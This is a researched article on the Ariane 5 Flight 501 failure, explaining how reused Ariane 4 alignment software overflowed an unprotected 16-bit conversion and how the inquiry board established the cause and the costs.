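# Ariane 5 Flight 501 and software reused outside its validated operating envelope

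## What happened on Flight 501?

Flight 501 was the first flight of Ariane 5, a heavy satellite launcher that the European Space Agency (ESA) developed as the successor to Ariane 4. The rocket lifted off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. It broke up about 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began, destroying the four scientific satellites on board. The fault was in guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had caused no trouble. The engines had worked properly. On Ariane 5's different trajectory, the software produced a number too large for the space allotted to it, and both of the rocket's guidance units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

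The accident has become a standard example of software reused outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it has been shown to work. Machine-learning models raise a similar concern, because their behaviour comes from training data and they may receive inputs quite unlike that data. Whether the comparison holds depends on the details of the flight. Most of these come from the official inquiry chaired by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, especially its public report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

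### The rocket and its guidance equipment

Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, had built its business on Ariane 4. By 1996 it held roughly 60 per cent of a launch market worth £1 billion a year, according to Wilkie's report in the Independent on the day of the accident, *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work* (1996). Ariane 5 was supposed to cut launch costs by 20 per cent by carrying two bulky satellites at a time. It weighed more than 700 tonnes at lift-off, and The Irish Times' *Engineers destroy Ariane-5 as rocket wanders off course* called it the biggest launcher ever made in Europe. It was to fly alongside Ariane 4 at first. ESA's statement on the day of the loss, *The first Ariane-5 flight did not result in validation* (1996), described the vehicle as entirely new in design, with engines ten times as powerful as those of the Ariane 4 series.

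Those engines are the Vulcain, which sits at the base of the core stage and burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and two solid-fuel boosters strapped to the core's sides. The rocket steers during the first part of the climb by swiveling their nozzles to point the exhaust to one side.

The rocket's inertial unit, or SRI (the French abbreviation that the inquiry used), measures the orientation and motion data needed for steering. It contains laser gyros that sense rotation, accelerometers that sense changes in velocity, and its own computer, which turns their readings into angles and speeds. The SRI sends the results along a shared data line, the databus, to the on-board computer (OBC). The OBC runs the flight program, works out what correction the rocket needs and moves the nozzles using valves and hydraulic actuators.

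Much of this equipment came in pairs. Flight 501 had two OBCs and two SRIs, and the SRIs had identical hardware and software. One SRI was active, meaning the OBC used its data. The other was on hot standby, running continuously so that it could take over at once. If the OBC detected that the active SRI had failed, it would switch to the standby SRI, provided that one was working.

Ariane 5 was a new launcher, but Lions describes its SRI as practically the same as the one then flying on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. Furniss reported in the trade weekly Flight International that the French firm Sextant Avionique made the SRI.

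Flight 501 carried four identical satellites called Cluster, a mission scientists had proposed in 1982. The satellites were to fly in a tetrahedron, hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart, and take three-dimensional measurements of the magnetosphere, the region of space dominated by the Earth's magnetic field. A single spacecraft cannot do this because its measurements cannot separate changes over time from changes over distance. Each satellite carried 11 instruments, and Irwin (1996), in *Years of work go up in smoke*, reported that hundreds of scientists in the United Kingdom alone were preparing to work on the data. ESA had given Cluster what it called a "free" launch because this was a test flight and the rocket might not work.

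### From ignition to break-up

Engineers time the launch from H0, the command to ignite the main engine. The Vulcain needs several seconds to build up thrust, and the boosters, which nobody can turn off once they are burning, light only after that. The first official account, ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), puts booster ignition and lift-off at H0 + 7.5 s. Each event in the flight therefore has two times, one counted from H0 and one from lift-off, and writers have often confused them. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), an otherwise careful critique of the inquiry by Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, says the rocket started to disintegrate 39 seconds after lift-off. The inquiry counted those 39 seconds from H0, so the rocket had been in the air for less than 32 seconds.

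The table gives both clocks, taking lift-off as H0 + 7.5 s.

| Event | Seconds after H0 | Seconds after lift-off |
|---|---|---|
| Command to ignite the main engine | 0 | −7.5 |
| Boosters ignite, rocket lifts off | 7.5 | 0 |
| End of the period of fully normal behaviour | 36 | 28.5 |
| Standby inertial unit (SRI 1) stops working | 36.7 | 29.2 |
| Active inertial unit (SRI 2) stops working | about 36.75 | about 29.25 |
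| Nozzles swing to their limits | 37 to 39 | 29.5 to 31.5 |
| Rocket breaks up | about 39 | about 31.5 |
| Last telemetry reaches the ground | 42 | 34.5 |

The countdown went smoothly until seven minutes before H0, when controllers held it because of poor visibility. Visibility improved as forecast, and H0 came at 09:33:59 local time, almost an hour after the launch window opened.

For the next 36 seconds almost nothing was amiss. In *Ariane-5*, de Dalmau and Gigou, two members of ESA's Ariane department, review the flight system by system, and the early deviations they list are typical of a first flight. The rocket left the pad with slightly less acceleration than planned. Thirty seconds in, it was 100 metres too low and flying at Mach 0.53 instead of the predicted 0.56, both within specification. At about H0 + 20 s, the hydraulic pressure in the actuators of the main engine's nozzle began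 to fluctuate. Because these actuators help steer the rocket, the inquiry board took note of the fluctuations, but it judged that they had no bearing on the loss. De Dalmau and Gigou attribute them to buffeting, an interaction between the airflow and the rear of the rocket.

In programming, an overflow happens when a number is too large for the storage a program tries to put it in. An exception is a signal that a program or processor raises when it cannot complete an operation normally.

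At H0 + 36.7 s, in the standby unit, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity overflowed. It belonged to software whose only useful work was on the launch pad. The overflow raised an exception, and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any exception. About 0.05 seconds later the same thing happened in the active unit. The OBC could not switch to the standby unit, which had stopped in the previous data cycle. (A cycle lasts 72 milliseconds. Some accounts, Le Lann's among them, give that figure as the gap between the two failures, but the board's own finding is the shorter interval.)

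The active unit was now sending diagnostic data instead of measurements, and the OBC treated it as flight data. The data wrongly indicated that the rocket had swung well away from its proper attitude, so the OBC ordered a large correction, first from the booster nozzles and slightly later from the Vulcain's. The booster nozzles swivelled to their limit, which Furniss gives as 6 degrees.

At that moment the rocket was travelling at Mach 0.7, or 857 kilometres an hour, at an altitude of 3,500 metres. It turned sharply, and its angle of attack, the angle between the direction it was pointing and the oncoming air, passed 20 degrees. A launcher is built to meet the air almost nose-on, and at this angle the sideways load tore the boosters away from the core stage. This broke the electrical links between the boosters and the core, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. Lions puts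 the destruction at about 4,000 metres, 1 kilometre from the pad. The two altitudes are consistent, because a rocket at 857 kilometres an hour covers nearly 240 metres each second and would have climbed most of the remaining 500 metres in two seconds.

Accounts still disagree about what destroyed the rocket. The board found that destruction began automatically when the rocket came apart, and ESA's notice of 6 June 1996 had already attributed it to the onboard system. The board's version deserves the most weight because the board had the telemetry and the wreckage. Wilkie, however, wrote on the evening of the launch that technicians had deliberately blown the rocket up as it veered off course, and the Irish Times quoted a spokesman for the French space agency, CNES, on the "decision" to destroy it. A picture caption by ESA (2023) also credited range safety officers. The press version may still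 be partly true. Wilkie also quotes ESA's head of the Ariane 5 programme, Raymond Orye, as describing an on-board mechanism that went off first, and adds that ground controllers then detonated the remains. If controllers did send such a command, it made no difference, because the rocket was already in pieces.

Nobody was hurt. About 100 guests watching from two miles away left in gas masks because the booster exhaust contains hydrochloric acid. More than 100 ESA sensors around the pad and in nearby towns showed that the acid had come down within 500 metres of the pad.

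### How the board knew

In a notice on 6 June, ESA said that suspicion was falling on the rocket's "electrical and software system". Four days later ESA and CNES, which managed the programme for ESA, announced an inquiry board in ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996). Lions chaired the board, with Lennart Lübeck of the Swedish Space Corporation as his deputy. The other seven members were Jean-Luc Fauquembergue of the French defence procurement agency, Gilles Kahn of INRIA, Wolfgang Kubbat of the Technical University of Darmstadt, Stefan Levedag of Daimler Benz Aerospace, Leonardo Mazzini of Alenia Spazio, Didier Merle of Thomson CSF, and Colin O'Halloran of Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency.

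The two agencies asked the board to determine the causes of the failure, judge whether the qualification and acceptance tests had been appropriate to the problem, and recommend how to correct it. The board began work on 13 June and dated its report 19 July, 36 days later.

ESA and CNES called the board independent, which is fair for its nine members, though three of them came from large aerospace and electronics companies. The five technical advisers who assisted them were closer to the project. One worked for CNES, one for ESA and one for Aerospatiale, which with CNES led the contractors building the rocket. It would have been hard to find people with no connection to the vehicle who understood it well enough, and the board's report was still critical of the programme.

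The evidence for the technical sequence is unusually good. Ground stations received telemetry until H0 + 42 s, about three seconds after the break-up, and investigators also had radar tracks, films and infrared images. From the telemetry alone, they could see the standby unit fail, then the active unit, then the nozzles swing over.

The data sent to the ground did not include failure details from the inertial unit that had been guiding the rocket. The designers had provided for only the first unit to fail to transmit these details, and the standby unit failed first. The guiding unit stored its record on board in a memory chip that keeps its contents without power, and that chip was somewhere in the debris.

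The debris lay over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna east of the pad. Search teams photographed and mapped the whole area and recorded the position of each piece by satellite navigation. Almost a hundred people, including firemen and legionnaires, worked over several weeks with helicopters and amphibious vehicles. They looked first for the parts that mattered to the investigation, and they found both inertial units. The memory readouts showed the exact state in which each computer had stopped.

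Meanwhile, the board examined the code. O'Halloran described this in an interview, Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). He and a colleague visited the company that had written the software, printed out the program, and worked through the source code and machine code alongside the telemetry. The diagnostic message from the failed unit included the error's location in the program, so they knew where to look. O'Halloran was speaking 24 years after the event, but on this point his account agrees with the report, which records that the code was consistent with the failure scenario.

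For the last piece of evidence, investigators ran the inertial unit's software on a computer in a simulated environment, using the trajectory that Flight 501 had actually flown. The same chain of events followed, ending in the same shutdown. With the telemetry, memory readouts, code and simulation all in agreement, the board declared the technical causes "established beyond reasonable doubt". The engineers who disagree with the board do so over what kind of mistake lay behind this sequence and whose mistake it was.

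A memory chip can show that a conversion overflowed, but not why somebody thought it never would. The board therefore relied on project documents and presentations by the project teams for the reasons behind design decisions, some of which were ten years old.

The board said that it consulted the telemetry but did not evaluate it as a whole, and that it did not review the complete launcher. Its recommendations cover only the areas it examined, mainly flight control and its software. The project teams did some of the remaining work, including the telemetry assessment that de Dalmau and Gigou used. The board also wrote a second, more technical report with restricted circulation. That report contains the detailed results of the memory readouts and code inspection, and the board's analysis of how the programme developed its software. Outside critics have mostly had to rely on the public report,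 and Le Lann acknowledges that his analysis rests on the board's published findings.

### What the loss cost

Published figures for the loss run from about $370 million to roughly twice that, mostly because they measure different things.

Le Lann puts the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, about $370 million, along with a year's delay, and popular accounts still repeat the dollar figure. In September 1996 ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the financial impact of the failure, up to the end of the rocket's qualification, at 288 million ECU (the accounting currency that preceded the euro), or just under 1.9 billion francs at the exchange rate of the time. Le Lann's figure is probably this estimate converted to francs, in which case it is the cost of getting the programme flying again and does not include the satellites. The headline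 of Aviation Week's *Mid-April reflight for Ariane 5; get-well costs $384 million* seems to refer to the same plan. By December ESA (1996) had raised its estimate to 313 million ECU.

Other writers reported the cost of the lost hardware. Wilkie reported that the rocket and its payload had cost around £500 million (about $760 million at the rate he uses elsewhere in the article) and that neither was insured. A doctoral student who had hoped to use the Cluster data told him that "no commercial insurer would touch it". A note in Flight International valued the four satellites at $400 million, which would leave about $360 million for the rocket. McMaster University's *The Ariane 5 explosion* gives the loss as 1.2 billion German marks, which is close to Wilkie's total.

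The often-quoted figure of $500 million is harder to confirm. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), a short article that did much to make the accident famous among programmers, refers to a "$500-million software error". *Satellite smash ups*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, gives the same sum for the Cluster mission alone. The figure is adequate as an order of magnitude. Many accounts, including *1 Teensy Little Bug, 1 Humongous Crash* (Gleick, 1996), also mention $7 billion, which is what Ariane 5 had cost to develop over ten years. Most of that investment was not lost in the explosion, because the design and the factories remained.

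The scientists eventually got their mission back. ESA first considered building a single replacement satellite, Phoenix, from spare parts, but then accepted that one spacecraft could not do the work of four. In March 1997, ESA's *Cluster will fly again!* (1997) announced a full set at an additional cost of 214 million ECU, including launches. Together with the December estimate for the rocket, this brought the extra spending to 527 million ECU. The new satellites went up in pairs in July and August 2000. They flew on Russian Soyuz rockets because Ariane 5 was by then too expensive for the project.

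## Why was launch-pad software running in flight, and why did its result overflow?

The number that overflowed came from the alignment function, the part of the inertial unit's software that works out which way is down and which is north while the rocket stands still. That job was finished by lift-off, but the function kept running into the flight because of an Ariane 4 rule about interrupted countdowns. The number overflowed because horizontal speed built up much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4.

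The failure required both the function running in flight and Ariane 5's higher speed. Ariane 4 had flown safely with the function running, and Ariane 5's speed would have done no harm if the function had stopped at lift-off.

### Finding down and north

An inertial unit measures only changes in velocity and direction. To calculate where the rocket is pointing, it must add those changes to a known starting attitude, which alignment supplies.

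Ariane's units are "strap-down" units, whose sensors are fixed to the vehicle and turn with it, so the computer has to calculate the vertical and then north. In an older type of unit, motors keep the sensors in a fixed orientation while the vehicle turns around them.

The software finds the vertical from the accelerometers, which register only the effect of gravity when the rocket is at rest. It finds north from the gyros, which are sensitive enough to detect the Earth's rotation of 15 degrees an hour. The axis of that rotation runs through the poles, so it shows where north lies. Because the rotation is very slow and the sensors have small errors, the software has to combine readings over a long period. A normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more.

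During that time the software also estimates the sensors' errors by assuming that the rocket is at a known place and is not moving. Suppose an axis meant to be horizontal is tilted by a thousandth of a radian, or about 0.06 degrees. A small part of gravity, about 0.01 metres per second squared, will register as sideways acceleration along that axis. After 100 seconds the unit will calculate that the rocket is moving sideways at 1 metre per second. The rocket is standing on its pad, so all of that velocity must be error, and the software can use it to correct for the tilt.

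The same reasoning fails once the rocket is moving, because the calculation attributes all real motion to the sensors. In a perfectly level unit, a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared would look like a tilt of nearly 6 degrees. This is why Lions describes the alignment function as "totally disrupted" in flight.

One of the function's results, horizontal bias (BH), is related to the horizontal velocity that the unit senses and indicates how precise the alignment remains over time. A large BH points to poor alignment on the pad, where there is no real horizontal velocity, but in flight it mostly reflects the rocket's actual horizontal motion. The board's public report does not give the formula for BH.

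BH did not steer the rocket. The board found that the alignment software produces meaningful results only before lift-off, and it traced the fatal nozzle commands to the failed inertial unit's diagnostic data. Le Lann writes instead that the unit sends BH to the on-board computer, which uses it to determine the nozzle commands. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own statement that the alignment task is useless after lift-off on Ariane 5, because the task would have been indispensable if BH had controlled the nozzles.

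### A rule for interrupted countdowns

The requirement to keep alignment running came from earlier models of Ariane and was more than ten years old by 1996. It was meant for an unlikely event, a hold in the last few seconds of the countdown.

On Ariane 4, the inertial unit entered flight mode, in which it navigates, 9 seconds before zero in the countdown. At 5 seconds before zero, the launcher began some operations that took several hours to reset. Controllers therefore had about four seconds in which they could stop the count and still hope to launch the same day. But if alignment had ended when flight mode began, a hold during those seconds would have required another 45 minutes to realign the unit. The launch window, the period in which a launch will put the satellites on the right path, may be too short for that delay.

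The designers therefore let alignment continue after flight mode began. They chose 50 seconds, based on the time the ground equipment needed to regain full control of the launcher after a hold. If a hold occurred, the unit would still be aligned when the ground equipment took over, and the countdown could soon restart.

The 50 seconds began with flight mode, whether or not the rocket had left the ground, so in a normal launch they ended in flight. According to the board, the extra running time was there for launches that stopped on the pad, and alignment served no purpose on Ariane 4 after lift-off. Le Lann says that the task "serves a particular purpose after lift-off" on that rocket, which appears to be a misreading. Lions thought it questionable to let alignment operate after lift-off even on a rocket that needed the quick restart.

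Ariane controllers used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989. According to ESA, that Ariane 4 lifted off on 8 August with the television satellite TV-Sat 2 and ESA's science satellite Hipparcos. ESA's *Hipparcos Launch* (1997), a catalogue entry for a videotape of the day, describes a final countdown in which the cryogenic arms, which connect the launch tower to the parts of the rocket that hold very cold propellant, failed to open. Arianespace's director general, Charles Bigot, then gave an explanation, and the rocket took off after another final countdown. Lions gives only the flight number and the year, but this was very probably the hold that the board had in mind.

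The feature had proved useful on Ariane 4, though only once in more than 80 Ariane launches. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it. The project kept it for what the board calls commonality, meaning that the two rockets would have essentially the same software. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless somebody could show the change was necessary.

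It is reasonable to want to leave working software unchanged. Any change may introduce a new fault, and engineers have to test the changed version. Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 were also due to fly side by side, so two versions would have meant maintaining two sets of code. But unchanged code can behave differently on a different rocket, and the quick-restart feature had no use on Ariane 5, so it offered no benefit to offset even a small risk of keeping it.

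On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before H0, and the launch-pad function was due to run for 50 seconds from then, until H0 + 47 s. Lift-off came at H0 + 7.5 s, so the function was due to run for 39.5 seconds of flight, which the board rounds to 40. The standby unit failed at H0 + 36.7 s, just over 10 seconds before the function was due to stop.

If the period had been 39 seconds instead of 50, it would have ended at H0 + 36 s, and BH would not have overflowed on this flight. Starting flight mode 9 seconds before H0, as on Ariane 4, would not have prevented the overflow, because the 50-second period would have ended at H0 + 41 s, more than 4 seconds too late.

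### Fitting the result into 16 bits

The inertial unit's computer calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number. Floating point works like scientific notation, in which some bits hold the digits and others hold the exponent. The usual 64-bit format can represent numbers up to about 10 to the power of 308, so BH was in no danger of exceeding its range.

The software then converted BH to a 16-bit signed integer, which normally holds a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Board member Colin O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle that the value was being sent to a 16-bit bus, which explains why the software had to fit it into 16 bits.

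BH, a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, had a limit of 32,767, far above the speed itself in metres per second. Flight 501 got only 1 kilometre from the pad in about 31 seconds, an average sideways speed of roughly 30 metres per second, and even a satellite in low orbit travels at less than 8,000 metres per second. BH may not have been in metres per second, but scaling probably explains much of the gap.

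An integer cannot store a fraction, and rounding 3.27 to 3 would lose most of the precision. Programmers instead choose a small unit, called a count, and store the number of counts in the value. With a count of 0.01, the program stores 3.27 as 327. The stored number therefore grows a hundred times faster than the value it represents.

As an invented example, suppose again that one count equals 0.01 units. A value of 200 becomes 20,000, which is within the limit of 32,767, but a value of 1,000 becomes 100,000, which is too large. The largest value that fits is 327.67, which can't be worked out from 32,767 without knowing the scale.

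A computer can deal with the 100,000 in three ways.

| Method | What the program stores | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and raise an exception | Nothing | Other software must decide what happens next |
| Hold at the nearest limit | 32,767 | The value is too low, but it is still large and positive |
| Keep only the lowest 16 bits, so that the number wraps round | −31,072 | The value has the wrong size and the wrong sign, and there is no warning |

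The last figure comes from subtracting 65,536, the number of 16-bit patterns, until the result falls within the range. One subtraction leaves 34,464, which is still too large, and a second leaves −31,072.

On Flight 501, the conversion raised an Operand Error exception and the unit shut down. Raising an exception is generally the most cautious of the three methods, because the other two pass on a wrong number without reporting an error. But on this flight a wrong number would almost certainly have been harmless, since the rocket did not need BH after lift-off.

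Scaling also makes the danger harder for a reviewer to see. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disputes that a written limit on BH would have made the error obvious. The reviewer would have to know the size of a count, multiply it by 32,767, and compare the result with the values that BH might reach in flight. If the limit came from the system specification instead, and the scaling did not cover the full specified range, the check could pass values that the conversion could not handle. Garlington adds that BH measures an error and should never be negative, so only the upper limit would matter in normal operation.

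A larger count would have raised the limit. In the invented example, a count of 0.05 turns 1,000 into 20,000, which fits. But the measurement would be coarser, because the stored value could change only in steps of 0.05. Fine steps are the natural choice for an alignment check on a motionless rocket, where the values of interest are small.

### Why Ariane 5 exceeded the limit

A launcher rises vertically from the pad, then gradually tilts towards its course. Its horizontal velocity depends on how quickly it gains speed and on how soon and how far it tilts. Ariane 5 had a high initial acceleration, and the board found that on its trajectory, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4.

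Nothing unusual about the 4 June launch contributed to the overflow. Thirty seconds after H0 the rocket was flying slightly slower than planned, so an Ariane 5 that followed its planned trajectory exactly would have exceeded the same limit, probably a moment sooner.

The Lions report states that BH could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, and that the margin was adequate. It gives no figure for the margin, but a rough estimate is possible because horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. If BH rises in proportion to horizontal velocity and that velocity grows at a steady rate, Ariane 4 would have needed 146 seconds to reach the limit, five times the 29.2 seconds Ariane 5 took after lift-off. When alignment stopped after about 40 seconds, BH would have been at 27 per cent of the limit.

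Assuming a steady rate is probably too simple, because a rocket gains horizontal speed slowly at first and faster as it tilts. If horizontal velocity grew with the square of time, Ariane 4 would have reached the limit after about 65 seconds, and BH would have been at about 38 per cent of the limit when alignment stopped. Under either assumption, more than half the range was still unused at that point.

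Under the same two assumptions, BH would have reached between 1.4 and 1.8 times the limit if the unit had kept running until H0 + 47 s. A limit twice as high would therefore have been enough to prevent the overflow throughout the alignment period on this flight. The exact relation between BH and velocity is not public, so these figures are only rough, but they suggest that BH would have exceeded the limit by a moderate amount.

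People on the programme knew that Ariane 5 would fly differently from Ariane 4. To see the danger, they also had to know that BH, a measure of alignment quality on the ground, would grow with the rocket's horizontal velocity in flight. Le Lann infers from the board's findings that the project never fully listed the external quantities the software depended on, such as horizontal velocity, and the internal values that varied with them, such as BH. Without that list, an engineer could have known the new trajectory and seen no reason to check the alignment software against it.

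### The conversion in the code

The board described the faulty conversion but did not print the code in its public report. A listing has circulated since. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), an article on the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, reproduces a scanned page of the listing and transcribes the parts that deal with vertical and horizontal bias.

The article gives no source for the scan, so the listing is less authoritative than the board's report, but the two match closely. The listing is in Ada, the language the board names. Consistent with the board's findings, it converts horizontal bias to a 16-bit signed integer without any check but checks similar values a few lines away.

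In the version of the code that palm123 types out, a single statement handles horizontal bias. It multiplies the calculated bias by 1/`C_M_LSB_BH`, converts the product to a 16-bit signed integer, and then passes on the same 16 bits as an unsigned number. The constant `C_M_LSB_BH` is the size of one count, and LSB stands for "least significant bit", the smallest step that an integer can record. The page does not give the constant's value, so the listing is not enough to work out how large a bias the unit could store.

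With English names in place of the French abbreviations, and without that last operation, the treatment of the two biases looks like this:

```ada
-- Vertical bias: check the size first
Counts := Integer_32 (Vertical_Bias / Vertical_Count);
if Counts > 32767 then
   Output_Vertical := 32767;
elsif Counts < -32768 then
   Output_Vertical := -32768;
else
   Output_Vertical := Integer_16 (Counts);
end if;

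-- Horizontal bias: convert at once
Output_Horizontal := Integer_16 (Horizontal_Bias / Horizontal_Count);
```

For vertical bias, the program first converts the scaled value to a 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers up to about 2.1 billion, and compares it with the two 16-bit limits. If the value is beyond either limit, the program uses the nearest limit instead, which is the second method in the table above. If the value fits, the program converts it to a 16-bit integer.

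The code converts the scaled horizontal bias (BH) to a 16-bit integer without first checking its range, and the processor raises an exception if the value is too large. The few lines of checking used for other variables would have held BH at 32,767 from H0 + 36.7 s until alignment ended about 10 seconds later. The output would have been wrong throughout, but this would not have affected the flight.

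The programmers checked some values before converting them but left adjacent ones unchecked. The scan shows two more values, labelled DON and DOE. The program checks DON, as it does vertical bias, but converts DOE directly, as it does horizontal bias. Lions confirms that the project partners had chosen which conversions to protect.

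## Why was the conversion left without protection?

The engineers who designed the inertial unit's software knew that some numbers might not fit into a 16-bit integer. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk of causing an Operand Error, and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias (BH), unprotected to save processor time, and they believed that BH would stay well below its limit.

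The converted value stayed within range on Ariane 4, and several writers have concluded that the decision to leave the conversion unprotected was sound when the engineers made it. The inquiry board's findings, however, suggest that the engineers were right about Ariane 4 but had not done the work needed to show it.

### A limit on the processor's workload

According to Lions, people on the project told the board that some conversions had no protection because the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80 per cent. The board's public report gives neither the computer's actual load nor the time the missing checks would have taken.

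The inertial unit is a real-time system, so a correct answer that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. Its computer had a base period of 1 millisecond. If the target applied to each period, the program had to leave 0.2 milliseconds free. Such a reserve leaves room for calculations that take longer than usual and for later additions to the program.

A range check takes processor time because the processor has to compare the value with an upper and a lower limit, and jump to other instructions if the value is outside them. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer carries out 1,000 instructions per millisecond and each check takes eight. Checking three variables every millisecond would use 2.4 per cent of the processor's time. If the program converted them only once every ten milliseconds, the checks would use 0.24 per cent on average.

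Kunne (1996), in the newsgroup discussion *Re: Ariane 5 failure*, defended leaving such checks out. He argued that one check slows a program only marginally, but that a consistent programmer would need checks everywhere, and that on Ariane 4 this one would have been "a waste of time". That is a good argument against checking everything, but it is weaker here because the engineers had already narrowed the problem to seven variables and only three more checks were in question. Unless the computer was already at its limit, it is hard to see how three checks could have put it over its processing budget.

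Le Lann asks where the figure of 80 per cent came from and what it guaranteed. An overall percentage does not ensure that every task finishes on time. Suppose one task needs 0.2 milliseconds in every millisecond, and another needs 3 milliseconds in every 6. Together they use 70 per cent of the processor. Both will finish on time if the processor can interrupt the long task, but if it cannot, the short task will miss at least two deadlines while it waits. Le Lann wanted a proof that the tasks would meet their deadlines, which requires analysing the worst case.

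He also suggests that the on-board computer could have checked the inertial units' output without adding to their workload. The check might have caught the diagnostic data before it reached the nozzles, but would not have saved the flight. Both units stopped during the conversion, so the on-board computer would have had no good data to use instead.

The engineers may have been able to remove the calculation that overflowed, rather than choose whether to add a check to it. In *Ariane notes*, Ladkin (2005), a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, summarises a paper by board member Colin O'Halloran. Ariane 4's original inertial unit had mechanical gyros, and engineers later replaced it with one that had laser gyros and new Ada software. The board's best guess was that the calculation had been meant for the mechanical gyros and made little sense in the new unit, even on Ariane 4. If that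 guess is right, removing the calculation would have saved more processor time than omitting its check.

### Physical limits and safety margins

The engineers left three variables unprotected because they reasoned that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. A physical limit, such as the maximum latitude of 90 degrees, is the same for every rocket, but a safety margin depends on how the rocket flies. It compares the largest value that engineers expect with the largest that the software can handle.

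The board did not say which description the engineers applied to BH. BH should be small on a motionless rocket. After lift-off, it stayed small only if the rocket gained horizontal speed slowly enough during the rest of the alignment period.

The programmers could not have established this from the code. As Le Lann points out, a programmer can set the range of a value that exists only inside a program, but physics determines the range of a value that depends on the rocket's motion. Somebody who knew the trajectory had to supply the greatest horizontal velocity during alignment, and somebody who understood the alignment calculation had to work out the resulting BH. White (1997), in another newsgroup post, supposed that systems engineers had told the programmers there would be no problem. He thought anyone who omits a check on such a conversion must test it thoroughly in simulation.

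Checks have drawbacks besides using processor time. Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software since 1984, warns that extra code can introduce new errors and that reviewers' time is limited. He also stresses how hard it can be to decide what a program should do when a check fails in flight. For BH, though, the choice was fairly easy. The published code sets a neighbouring variable to the nearest limit when it grows too large, and it could have done the same for BH.

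### Was the analysis right for Ariane 4?

Jézéquel and Meyer, in *Design by Contract* (1997), say that the analysis was right for the Ariane 4 trajectory but not for Ariane 5. They add that engineers who have proved that a condition cannot happen are entitled not to check for it. Nuseibeh, in *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?* (1997), similarly considers the decision to leave the conversion unprotected correct when the engineers made it, because their main concern was to keep the processor's workload under 80 per cent. He faults the project for not reviewing the risk when the requirements changed.

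The board found no sign that the Ariane engineers had proved an overflow impossible. Such a proof would have justified leaving out the check.

The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also found that when the engineers decided to leave the conversion unprotected, nobody had analysed or fully understood what values BH might take if alignment continued after lift-off. The board called the reasoning about BH "faulty", which is a stronger criticism than calling it outdated.

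The board also found that BH had an adequate margin on Ariane 4, so the engineers' conclusion was true of that rocket even though they had not shown it.

Eachus, another newsgroup contributor, gives a different history. He writes that engineers did "lots of calculations" and stopped alignment 40 seconds into the flight partly so that BH would never overflow, and that the Ariane 4 requirements documented all of this. The board, however, attributed the length of the alignment period only to the needs of the ground equipment after a hold. His version also fits poorly with the rough estimate that BH was below 40 per cent of its limit when alignment ended on Ariane 4. If overflow had been the main constraint, the engineers could have let alignment run longer.

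Some of the decisions were ten years old when the board examined them, so somebody may have done a calculation that later went missing. But a missing calculation would not have helped the Ariane 5 engineers.

A written calculation would have been useful because it would have included the trajectory. Suppose it had put the highest value of BH on Ariane 4 at 30 per cent of the limit, a large margin that would let BH triple without overflowing. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. If BH rose in proportion, it would reach 150 per cent of the limit. An engineer could have found this with one multiplication, but not from the phrase "large margin of safety", which contains no figure.

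This also limits Nuseibeh's defence of the decision. Saving processor time may have been a reasonable priority, but the engineers could not judge the risk without an estimate of BH in flight. His advice to review risky decisions when requirements change is sound, provided reviewers can find those decisions and see what they depend on.

### An assumption that reviewers could not easily find

The board found no reference in the source code to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project partners had agreed on the assumption behind this decision, but the large volume of documentation obscured it from outside reviewers. The board did not think anyone had hidden it deliberately.

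It is unclear what the documents said about BH. Jézéquel and Meyer write that an obscure part of one document stated the requirement that BH fit into 16 bits. Garlington doubts this, because he reads the board's remarks as being about the reason for omitting protection, and he finds them ambiguous about whether any document stated even that reason clearly. His reading is closer to the board's wording. A reviewer who found a numerical limit on BH could have asked whether Ariane 5 would exceed it, but a note that BH needed no protection would have given the reviewer little reason to ask.

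The board also noted that the unit's system specification did not list the operating restrictions that resulted from how engineers had built the unit. It wanted to require such a list for every mission-critical device and recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code.

Partners at several contractual levels made the decision jointly. The board named no company or person as responsible, and Furniss quotes the chairman of CNES, Alain Bensoussan, as saying of the contractor team, "We are all at fault". Approval at several levels did little to make the decision safer if every partner accepted the same reasoning and none calculated BH for a real trajectory.

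### What would protection have done on Flight 501?

A check would have had to do more than detect the overflow, because the computer detected it anyway. The unit reportedly used a Motorola processor. According to a manual quoted in a newsgroup post by Silva (2002), these processors raise an Operand Error when a value is too large for the integer format, even if the program doesn't check for this. The unit's specification then required the computer to shut down.

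A range check before the conversion would have prevented the exception, so the shutdown rule would not have applied. If BH had been protected like the variable next to it in the listing, it would have been held at its limit. That value would have been wrong, but the flight did not need it. In a message that McCabe (1996) quotes in *Re: Ariane 5 - not an exception?*, Garlington reads the board's report as meaning that the alignment function was running but not correcting the unit's output. Both units could therefore have continued to measure the rocket's attitude.

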